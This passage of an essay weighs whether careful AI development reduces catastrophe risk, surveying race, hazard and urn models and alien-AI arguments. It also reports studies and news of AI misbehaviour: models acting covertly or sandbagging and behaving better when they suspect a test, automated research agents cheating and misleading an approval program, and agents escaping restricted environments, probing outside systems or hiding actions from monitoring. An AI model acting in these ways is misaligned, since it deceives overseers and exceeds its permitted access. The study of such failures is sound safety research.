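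A single developer could therefore say, with some justification, that its own care makes little difference, but a government that could bind all ten developers would be wrong to say the same. However, each developer may lose out to the others by being careful.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. Once a team has won, the outcome depends only on its own level of safety. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

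A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a successful AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

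s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
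| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams means less risk in every column. Suggested ways to reduce it include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then probably very capable and has little need to take risks.

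"Racing to the Precipice", which models teams competing to build advanced AI, reports the surprising result that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an extra reason to take risks.

In the model's equilibria all the teams choose at once, but the model can also show the effect of one team's restraint. Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) don't know their capabilities, and one commits to complete safety. If the other stays at a safety level of 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 44 percent. But a rival that sees the commitment and believes it has less need to cut corners. Its best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, which lowers the risk to about 12 percent. The careful team's expected payoff also rises,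 from 0.25 to 0.33. The effect of one developer's care can therefore depend mostly on how the others respond.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is less encouraging about that response. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. Each laboratory gains commercially by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates.

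In Gan's main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 percent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Without a slower pace, making every laboratory devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would reduce the chance only to 53.6 percent.

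Gan calls the inputs behind these figures illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures aren't estimates of the real risk, but they show that the chance of catastrophe can be 75 percent even when care could remove nearly all of that risk if everyone took it together.

Firms might slow down together without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability is above the safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is a race. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer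 an equilibrium but pacing still is.

A more dangerous technology can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, which is a problem for the argument that high risk makes care futile. But this effect requires the firms to understand the danger. In the model they know exactly how the hazard depends on capability, whereas real developers disagree about it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress may build up a lead before its rival reacts. The 2013 result on information seems to be the opposite because teams in that model choose their safety once and can't respond to each other, so they mainly use information to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use information to check whether their rival is still holding back.

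Countries might also restrain themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each of two countries either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a level of 0.85 in the main case. How much racing helps depends on σ, the model's parameter for technological uncertainty. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, a racing country wins 73 percent of the time if σ is 0.15, but only 52.5 percent if σ is 1.5. At the higher σ, the small advantage from racing does little to offset the extra danger.

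### A danger that returns every year

A civilisation that survives one dangerous moment may still face the same danger the following year. If the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet) is a constant h, the chance of surviving for t years is

(1 − h)^t.

A civilisation that faces a 1 percent hazard each year has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If care cuts the hazard to 0.1 percent a year, the chance rises to 90 percent. Over 10,000 years, the chance is practically zero at the higher rate and only about 1 in 22,000 at the lower rate, so care saves almost no civilisations for that long.

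Care still extends the average civilisation's lifespan from about 100 years to about 1,000. Most people would place great value on 900 more years of human life, though someone who cares only about whether humanity eventually reaches the stars may call this futile.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) proposed a model of this kind to explain the Great Filter. Let E be the number of people or groups able to end a civilisation, and let P be each one's chance of doing so in a given year. The civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. This is the many-developers formula repeated every year.

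Sotos thinks biotechnology could make E very large. To estimate how large, he searched PubMed, an index of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found about 1.5 million author names, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If a million people could release a deadly organism, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the median civilisation would last about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would last 56,000 years.

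That last figure holds only if every civilisation has the same hazard and it never changes. If just one civilisation in a million reduced its hazard almost to zero, about one in a million would still exist after 56,000 years, and the filter would be weaker by a factor of 10^18. Sotos doubts that defences can remove the danger altogether, because every new kind of attack may need its own defence, which people would have to make, distribute and decide to use before the attack took hold. He still urges civilisations to work on defence, which in his model reduces E.

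Care does much more good if the danger eventually ends, for instance because an aligned AI might stop anyone from releasing a misaligned one. If a civilisation has to get through only one dangerous century, the reduction in hazard in the earlier example raises its chance of surviving for good from 37 to 90 percent, instead of only postponing catastrophe.

But care can also lengthen the dangerous period. If it halves the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year but extends the period from 100 years to 200, the chance of getting through stays at 37 percent. Anyone who recommends slowing down therefore needs to explain why it would lower the total risk rather than spread it over more years.

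Gan's model gives one possible explanation. He separates the hazard of having a powerful system, which builds up month by month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance, however long it takes. Safety research lowers both, and in his main scenario a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Developers who slow down spend longer at each level but reach it knowing more about safety. If safety knowledge didn't grow, and all the danger came from having the systems, slowing down would make catastrophe more likely.

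Gan also includes no risk after the takeoff is complete. One reason to expect none is that a very capable AI that people still control could help them align its successors. So his 4.1 percent is the risk from a dangerous period with a definite end.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if we survive the next few centuries. The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations inventing technologies that could destroy them. In his account, some set limits and survive, while others, less lucky or less prudent, die out.

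Thorstad starts with a model in which each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is worth four centuries if r is 20 percent and almost a thousand if r is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks as they are, adds f × v whether r is large or small, because when the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save us but the future it saves is worth less in expectation.

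A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century of human life. That is a huge benefit by ordinary standards, but far smaller than the astronomical value people often claim for reducing existential risk.

A much larger value is possible if the danger ends after N centuries and the risk then falls to a low level, r_low. Nearly all the additional value comes from the term

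f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe,

where V_safe, the value of the safe future, is v(1 − r_low)/r_low. The table gives the total value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 percent.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 |

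Reducing the risk is extremely valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad thinks it is probably false that both conditions hold. *High risk, low reward* (2023), a later version of his argument, again concludes that lowering risk is much less valuable if the risk is high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) adds that leading estimates of this value are too high, partly because they ignore background risk, the danger from sources other than the one being reduced.

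Settling other planets would help protect us from an asteroid, but much less from a misaligned AI that can travel too. An aligned AI that protects us is a more promising reason to expect the danger to end, though it would have to protect us for thousands of centuries to justify the largest figures in the table.

Thorstad gives reasons to think that V in the condition (p₀ − p₁) × V > C is smaller than many people assume. Even if he is right, p₀ − p₁ could still be large, so his argument doesn't support the claim that care makes no difference to the risk. Cutting the risk in the coming century would still protect the people who live in it.

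### Inventions nobody can take back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and we can't put any ball back.

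He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would eventually have failed, since other physicists would have had the same idea. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world, so somebody would have destroyed a city, and then somebody else would have destroyed another.

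Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone strongly opposes, and they can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

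A simple formula shows where care comes in. Suppose each invention has a chance b of being a black ball, and each black ball has a chance d of destroying the civilisation that draws it. The chance of surviving k inventions is then

(1 − b × d)^k.

If b is 1 in 100 and every black ball is fatal, a civilisation has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 inventions. If better institutions reduce d to 1 in 100, the chance rises to 95 percent, even though the civilisation draws the same balls. Inventing more slowly spreads the 500 draws over a longer time, which only delays the catastrophe unless the civilisation uses that time to strengthen its institutions.

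Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He stresses that it doesn't imply we are doomed. A general defence against black balls of the easy-bomb kind would require constant surveillance of everyone, in some cases before the invention appears. Surveillance on that scale could cause disasters of its own, and he doesn't claim to have settled whether it is desirable. More limited measures could reduce particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own the machine.

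The urn model, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, fits AI imperfectly because developers influence how an AI behaves. Safety research may be able to turn a black ball into a less harmful grey one, but one group's success wouldn't be enough if others could still easily build a dangerous version. If every civilisation can invent much the same technologies, a high base rate of misaligned AI would suggest that few of them develop adequate institutions in time, though that alone doesn't determine Earth's chances.

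### Could safety make the eventual failure worse?

In all the models so far, care can be useless in some circumstances, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that it could be harmful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will help her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her. They apply the same reasoning to AI.

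1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't take the safety measures.

The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It presents the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone would accept, and discusses three ways to resist the argument.

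An optimist rejects premise 1 and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can get. Each step closer to perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if an AI's power to protect people keeps pace with its power to harm them, random fluctuations will sometimes make the power to harm greater.

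These points show that safety will never be perfect, but long-term survival doesn't require perfect safety. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years. It never reaches zero, but it shrinks so quickly that the chance of surviving forever is about 82 percent. The main problem for optimists is that fallible people and devices may keep the hazard from falling below some minimum level. Failure would then be certain in the long run, as it is with any constant hazard.

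Those who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail but deny premise 2, because they think we can limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that some mitigation postpones the failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that the argument doesn't apply to some measures. If there are handles fixed to the rock, the climber can grab one as she falls, so a fall from higher up may hurt her less.

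The third response, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to consider everything that happens, not only the first failure. Their own example supports it well. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that AI is less predictable. People might protect the town better if the village is destroyed, and making AI seem safe might attract money that makes the final disaster happen sooner.

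The argument that care does harm by delaying failure until AI is more powerful depends on how people react to small disasters. If a failure that kills 10,000 people leads everyone to abandon dangerous AI, a careless civilisation is better off, because the small failure prevents a larger one. If people repair the fault and carry on, a careless civilisation suffers the small failure and later the large one too. The argument also fails once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, if that is the worst it can do, because a later failure is then no worse than an earlier one.

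Even if the argument is sound, it counts only against safety measures that let people build more powerful systems than they otherwise would, not against refusing to build them. The paper mentions bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its view, and both are forms of careful development.

| Model | What care does | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
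| One test, difficulty unknown by orders of magnitude | Prevents: each doubling of effort adds the same amount | Futile if no amount of work is enough |
| One test, logistic curve | Prevents, but is nearly futile when failure is almost certain | More effective when success and failure are about equally likely |
| Many independent developers | Prevents a little if one developer is careful, and much more if all are | Futile in practice if one developer among very many acts alone |
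| A race that only one team wins | Prevents if teams become safer together | Less effective if a careful team's rivals don't respond |
| Constant hazard | Delays | Prevents if the hazard later falls fast enough |
| Hazard that ends | Prevents | Futile if care lengthens the danger as much as it lowers the yearly risk |
| Urn of inventions | Delays if it only slows invention, prevents if it improves institutions | Futile if no feasible institutions can contain a black ball |
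| Doomed climb | Delays, and makes the first failure worse | Prevents if failure isn't certain or if care means not climbing |

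## What evidence on Earth shows about the effect of care

Models of races and recurring hazards rest on the assumption that safety work makes AI systems safer. Researchers on Earth can test this assumption by training two copies of an AI model differently and comparing how they behave. Because the copies start out the same, the comparison avoids the confounding that could make careful civilisations look worse than careless ones.

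Such experiments are directly relevant to the odds version of the futility argument, the claim that our precautions don't improve our chances. They can't show how common misaligned AI is elsewhere or whether other civilisations' precautions work.

### Training models not to act covertly

An AI is scheming if it pursues goals its makers would reject and hides this from them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which reports an experiment on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, because these are easier to detect than hidden goals. They gave the models written principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these principles before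 acting.

They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The researchers had designed the situations to tempt the models, so these aren't rates for ordinary use. In a harder test, they applied the training to a model they had taught to pursue hidden goals. The model largely stopped pursuing them, but the researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched more thoroughly.

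The main complication is that the models often recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes said so in their written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered this reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show unawareness. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. They could study this only because the models reasoned in mostly readable English, which later models may not do.

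Suppose, using invented figures, that a model acts covertly in 16 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it suspects one test in five, testers will measure a rate of 13 percent. If training only makes it better at recognising tests, so that it suspects nine in ten, the measured rate falls to 2.5 percent, but the model still acts covertly in 16 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test.

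More tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a model behaves differently outside them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two reasons why it might. Its good behaviour may depend by accident on features that the tests share, or it may use those features to decide which goals to pursue. The second is much more dangerous, but the model's behaviour in the tests can't show which is true.

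### Automated research on ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* whether AI agents could do some of the safety work themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten failures in other models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted).

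Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks, and the agents shared what they learned. The researchers didn't let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model, and rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general ability.

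The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 40 percent to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so they couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

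For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than no training in almost all tests with Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Effort aimed at a single measure may therefore achieve much less than the improved score suggests.

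Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

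If safety work comes to need so few resources, a civilisation could make several more of the doublings of effort in Cotton-Barratt's model. But agents can increase only the kinds of work they do well, and these ten failures were chosen partly because people already knew how to measure them.

An early experiment tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent for alignment on the Petri tests, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which partly addresses the difficulty in the anti-scheming study.

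This is an encouraging sign that AI can help align its successors, but the two models differed little in ability. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and half-hour experiments would miss those.

The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The researchers point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent could be much harder to catch.

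Other results suggest that this kind of work can succeed but can also backfire. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built another automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one way of tricking models into answering harmful requests. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, took 108 models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave and tested seven methods for making their answers more consistent. The methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy.

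In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about mistakes that nobody notices. If researchers can't find a way to align the next AI, they know it and can refuse to build it. If automated research gives them a convincing but wrong answer, they may go ahead with false confidence. This is more likely for questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a set of safety results justifies trusting a new system. In the study of ten failures, benchmarks settle whether an answer is right, so the study's success is weak evidence about these harder questions.

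Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that effort has no effect on how AI systems behave. Someone who thinks such effort is futile can accept all the results and reply that the most important failures will appear only in much more capable systems, perhaps without warning. Experiments on present systems can't rule that out, but supporting it requires an argument about AI itself, which a high rate of misaligned AI among other civilisations doesn't provide.

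### Whether developers act on warnings

Safety research can reduce risk only if developers use it, and using it can delay their models and take resources from other work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had started the large run on 28 August.

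OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Staff were expected to stop an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The futility argument's fifth premise refers to burdens like these, and in this case a developer decided that the added security justified them.

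In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

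If the fixes work, the pause therefore did more than delay the danger. Earlier in the year, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

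Both pauses came after something had already gone wrong. In another case, a warning from testing stopped a model's release, at least for the time being. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. We can't tell from reports of a company's own decisions how much harm it avoided, since we don't know what the model would have done.

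A decision by Anthropic is evidence to the contrary. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the competitive pressure that race models describe.

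Anthropic could still pause work after the change. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post, it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. But a company that can choose whether to pause offers less protection than one that is required to, particularly if the danger is greatest when the race is closest.

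So developers respond to at least some warnings, and their behaviour is not fixed in advance. The responses were short, though, and mostly concerned visible failures. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a capable misaligned AI might conceal its goals until it no longer needed to. Developers would then have no incident to react to until it was too late.

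### Risk with and without serious effort

A few researchers have estimated the risk of catastrophe under different amounts of effort. Toby Ord did so in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Kokotajlo in the 80,000 Hours interview, and Greenblatt (2025) in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which compares possible plans. These estimates are guesses at p₀ and p₁ in the formula (p₀ − p₁) × V > C.

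| Who | Outcome | Risk with less effort | Risk with more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause this century | About 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | 75% | 7% |
| Kokotajlo | Loss of control in a race; total catastrophe under his plan | More than 50% | About 15% |

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. His overall estimate of the risk, 1 in 6, already assumes that people will make substantial efforts to reduce growing dangers. Without those efforts, he said, we would be heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, a 1 in 3 risk. He expected us to remove one bullet, and thought we might remove the other if we really tried.

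Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10. He started from what he took to be the experts' general view, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. His figure implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives in that time. He warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That uncertainty is larger than the twofold difference he expected effort to make, although the same error could affect his estimates of the risk with and without that effort and leave their ratio unchanged.

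Greenblatt distinguishes five situations by how much political will there is to reduce the risk. In the first, strong international cooperation gives researchers ten years for safety work. In the second, the American government secures a lead of one to three years, and in the third, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, a small team inside a company works on the problem with little support, and in the fifth, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. His estimates of the risk rise from 7 percent in the first situation to 75 percent in the last.

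Some of that difference may be due to confounding, since a world that can cooperate for ten years might also have better institutions or a clearer warning of the danger.

Kokotajlo's figure of 15 percent is for the plan in *AI 2040*, published by his group, the AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly automating its own development, publish their research and verify each other's compliance. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which gives researchers time to build trustworthy human-level AIs that help them align stronger ones. The group recommends the plan but gives it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

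The effect of care can depend on whether people keep it up. Kokotajlo also thinks a slowdown could make things worse if it collapsed. Computing power would have accumulated in the meantime, so a renewed race might begin with ten or a hundred times as much and go even faster. His group therefore proposes ways for each country to disable the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down.

All three people expect effort to reduce the risk considerably, and two think catastrophe is more likely than not without it. But these estimates are personal judgements by people who work on these dangers. Each relies on an assumption about how well care works, so the estimates can't confirm that it does.

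A lower estimate of AI risk in future would not by itself prove that effort succeeded. Ord makes this point with climate change. Expected warming fell partly because people cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because evidence suggested that the climate may be less sensitive than people feared, in which case some of the risk had never been as high as they thought. Estimates of AI risk could fall for either reason, and only a fall of the first kind would be a result of care.

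## Whether other civilisations' AIs make care pointless

The argument that care is futile has two versions. In the arrival version, careful development might keep Earth's own AI safe but would not protect anyone from an AI built elsewhere. In the replacement version, care could save humanity, but other civilisations would make up for our absence if we died out. To judge either version, we need to know how soon others would get here and what they would do with the space.

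### How much foreign AI adds to the risk

Let H be the chance that an AI built on Earth causes a catastrophe within some period, and let F be the chance that an AI from elsewhere does so in the same period. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − H)(1 − F).

If care lowers the home risk from H₀ to H₁, the total risk falls by

(H₀ − H₁)(1 − F).

Foreign AI therefore reduces the benefit of care by the fraction F. If F is close to 1, care achieves almost nothing, which is the arrival version's conclusion. If F is one in a million, care keeps 99.9999 percent of its benefit.

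We can roughly estimate F from models of expanding civilisations. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we could meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years, which is 2 million to 20 million centuries. If a meeting is equally likely in every century and the average wait is that long, the chance of one in any given century is between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 2 million.

Tristan Cook's version of the model gives a similar figure. In his best-fitting simulated world, the chance that light from a grabby civilisation reaches us in the next hundred years is about 1 in 20 million.

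The chance of an arrival this century is probably lower still, because we don't see anyone coming. An AI that is still invisible today can arrive within a hundred years only if it travels close behind its own light. At 80 percent of light speed, it falls a year further behind for every four light years it covers, so it must have set out from within 400 light years of us. To arrive from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, it would have to travel at more than 99.996 percent of light speed. (This doesn't rule out expansion that is hard to see, such as the small, quiet probes that Ivliev describes.)

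Estimates of the risk from our own AI are far higher. Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for this century is two million times the lower estimate for foreign AI. Even if his figure is a thousand times too high, the risk from our own AI is still 2,000 times that estimate. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gave a figure of about 90 percent, assuming that nobody enforces a global moratorium, in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum.

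The foreign figures include grabby civilisations with aligned AI, some of which might treat us well. They also depend on the assumption that grabby civilisations exist, which Cook's results make doubtful under SSA.

### Longer periods

The comparison changes over longer periods. If the chance of an arrival stays constant, it adds up as follows.

| Period | Average wait of 2 billion years | Average wait of 200 million years |
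|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 100 million years | 5% | 39% |
| 1 billion years | 39% | 99% |

So the arrival version is badly wrong about this century, but it could be right that somebody will eventually come. Even then, care would have been worthwhile for everyone who lived before the arrival, which might be hundreds of millions of years away.

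Humanity could also have spread beyond Earth before the others arrive. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how much space a latecomer can still claim. In his model, two civilisations expand at the same speed, and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The younger one starts expanding when it first sees the older one expand. By then the older one has a long head start, because light from the start of its expansion took a long time to arrive.

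Suppose the two civilisations start 3 billion light years apart. By Olson's formula, if both expand at 0.3 times the speed of light, the younger one gets about 55 percent of the space it would have had without a rival. Its share drops to 27 percent at 0.6 times the speed of light, 6 percent at 0.9 and 0.6 percent at 0.99. Faster expansion helps the older civilisation more, because it can use its head start to cut the younger one off.

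We don't see an expanding civilisation, so any rival at that distance has a shorter head start than this and would leave us more territory. But a civilisation that destroys itself before it expands gets none. Whether our descendants have any territory when they meet another civilisation may therefore depend on how carefully people develop AI now.

Olson assumes that the two sides don't share galaxies or fight over them. If an older AI could take settled galaxies by force, arriving first would offer little protection, and the arrival version would remain a serious argument about the very distant future. Olson also gives a reason not to rely on aliens being peaceful: even if most advanced species don't want to expand, a few might design a superintelligence carelessly, and such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

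### Alien AI as a reason to hurry

The economist Wim Naudé, by contrast, argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developing AI faster may be a wise precaution, because we may need advanced AI of our own to detect and resist alien AI. He writes that an alien AI may eventually wipe us out if we don't have such AI, and that having it would give us at least a small chance of survival.

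Naudé gives two reasons to expect alien AI to be dangerous. One is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. Civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, and any of them might suddenly become much more powerful, so each is safest if it hides and destroys anyone it discovers. The other is what Naudé calls the galactic colonization imperative. Planets have limited resources, evolution may favour civilisations that spread, and a civilisation that stays at home may end up surrounded by those that spread.

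Naudé presents the dark forest as a game. Earth either broadcasts or stays silent, and a neighbour that hears a broadcast can reply, keep quiet or strike. If it strikes, Earth loses 1 and the neighbour gains δ, because Earth can never attack it. Both sides get 0 from every other outcome, so the neighbour should strike and Earth should stay silent.

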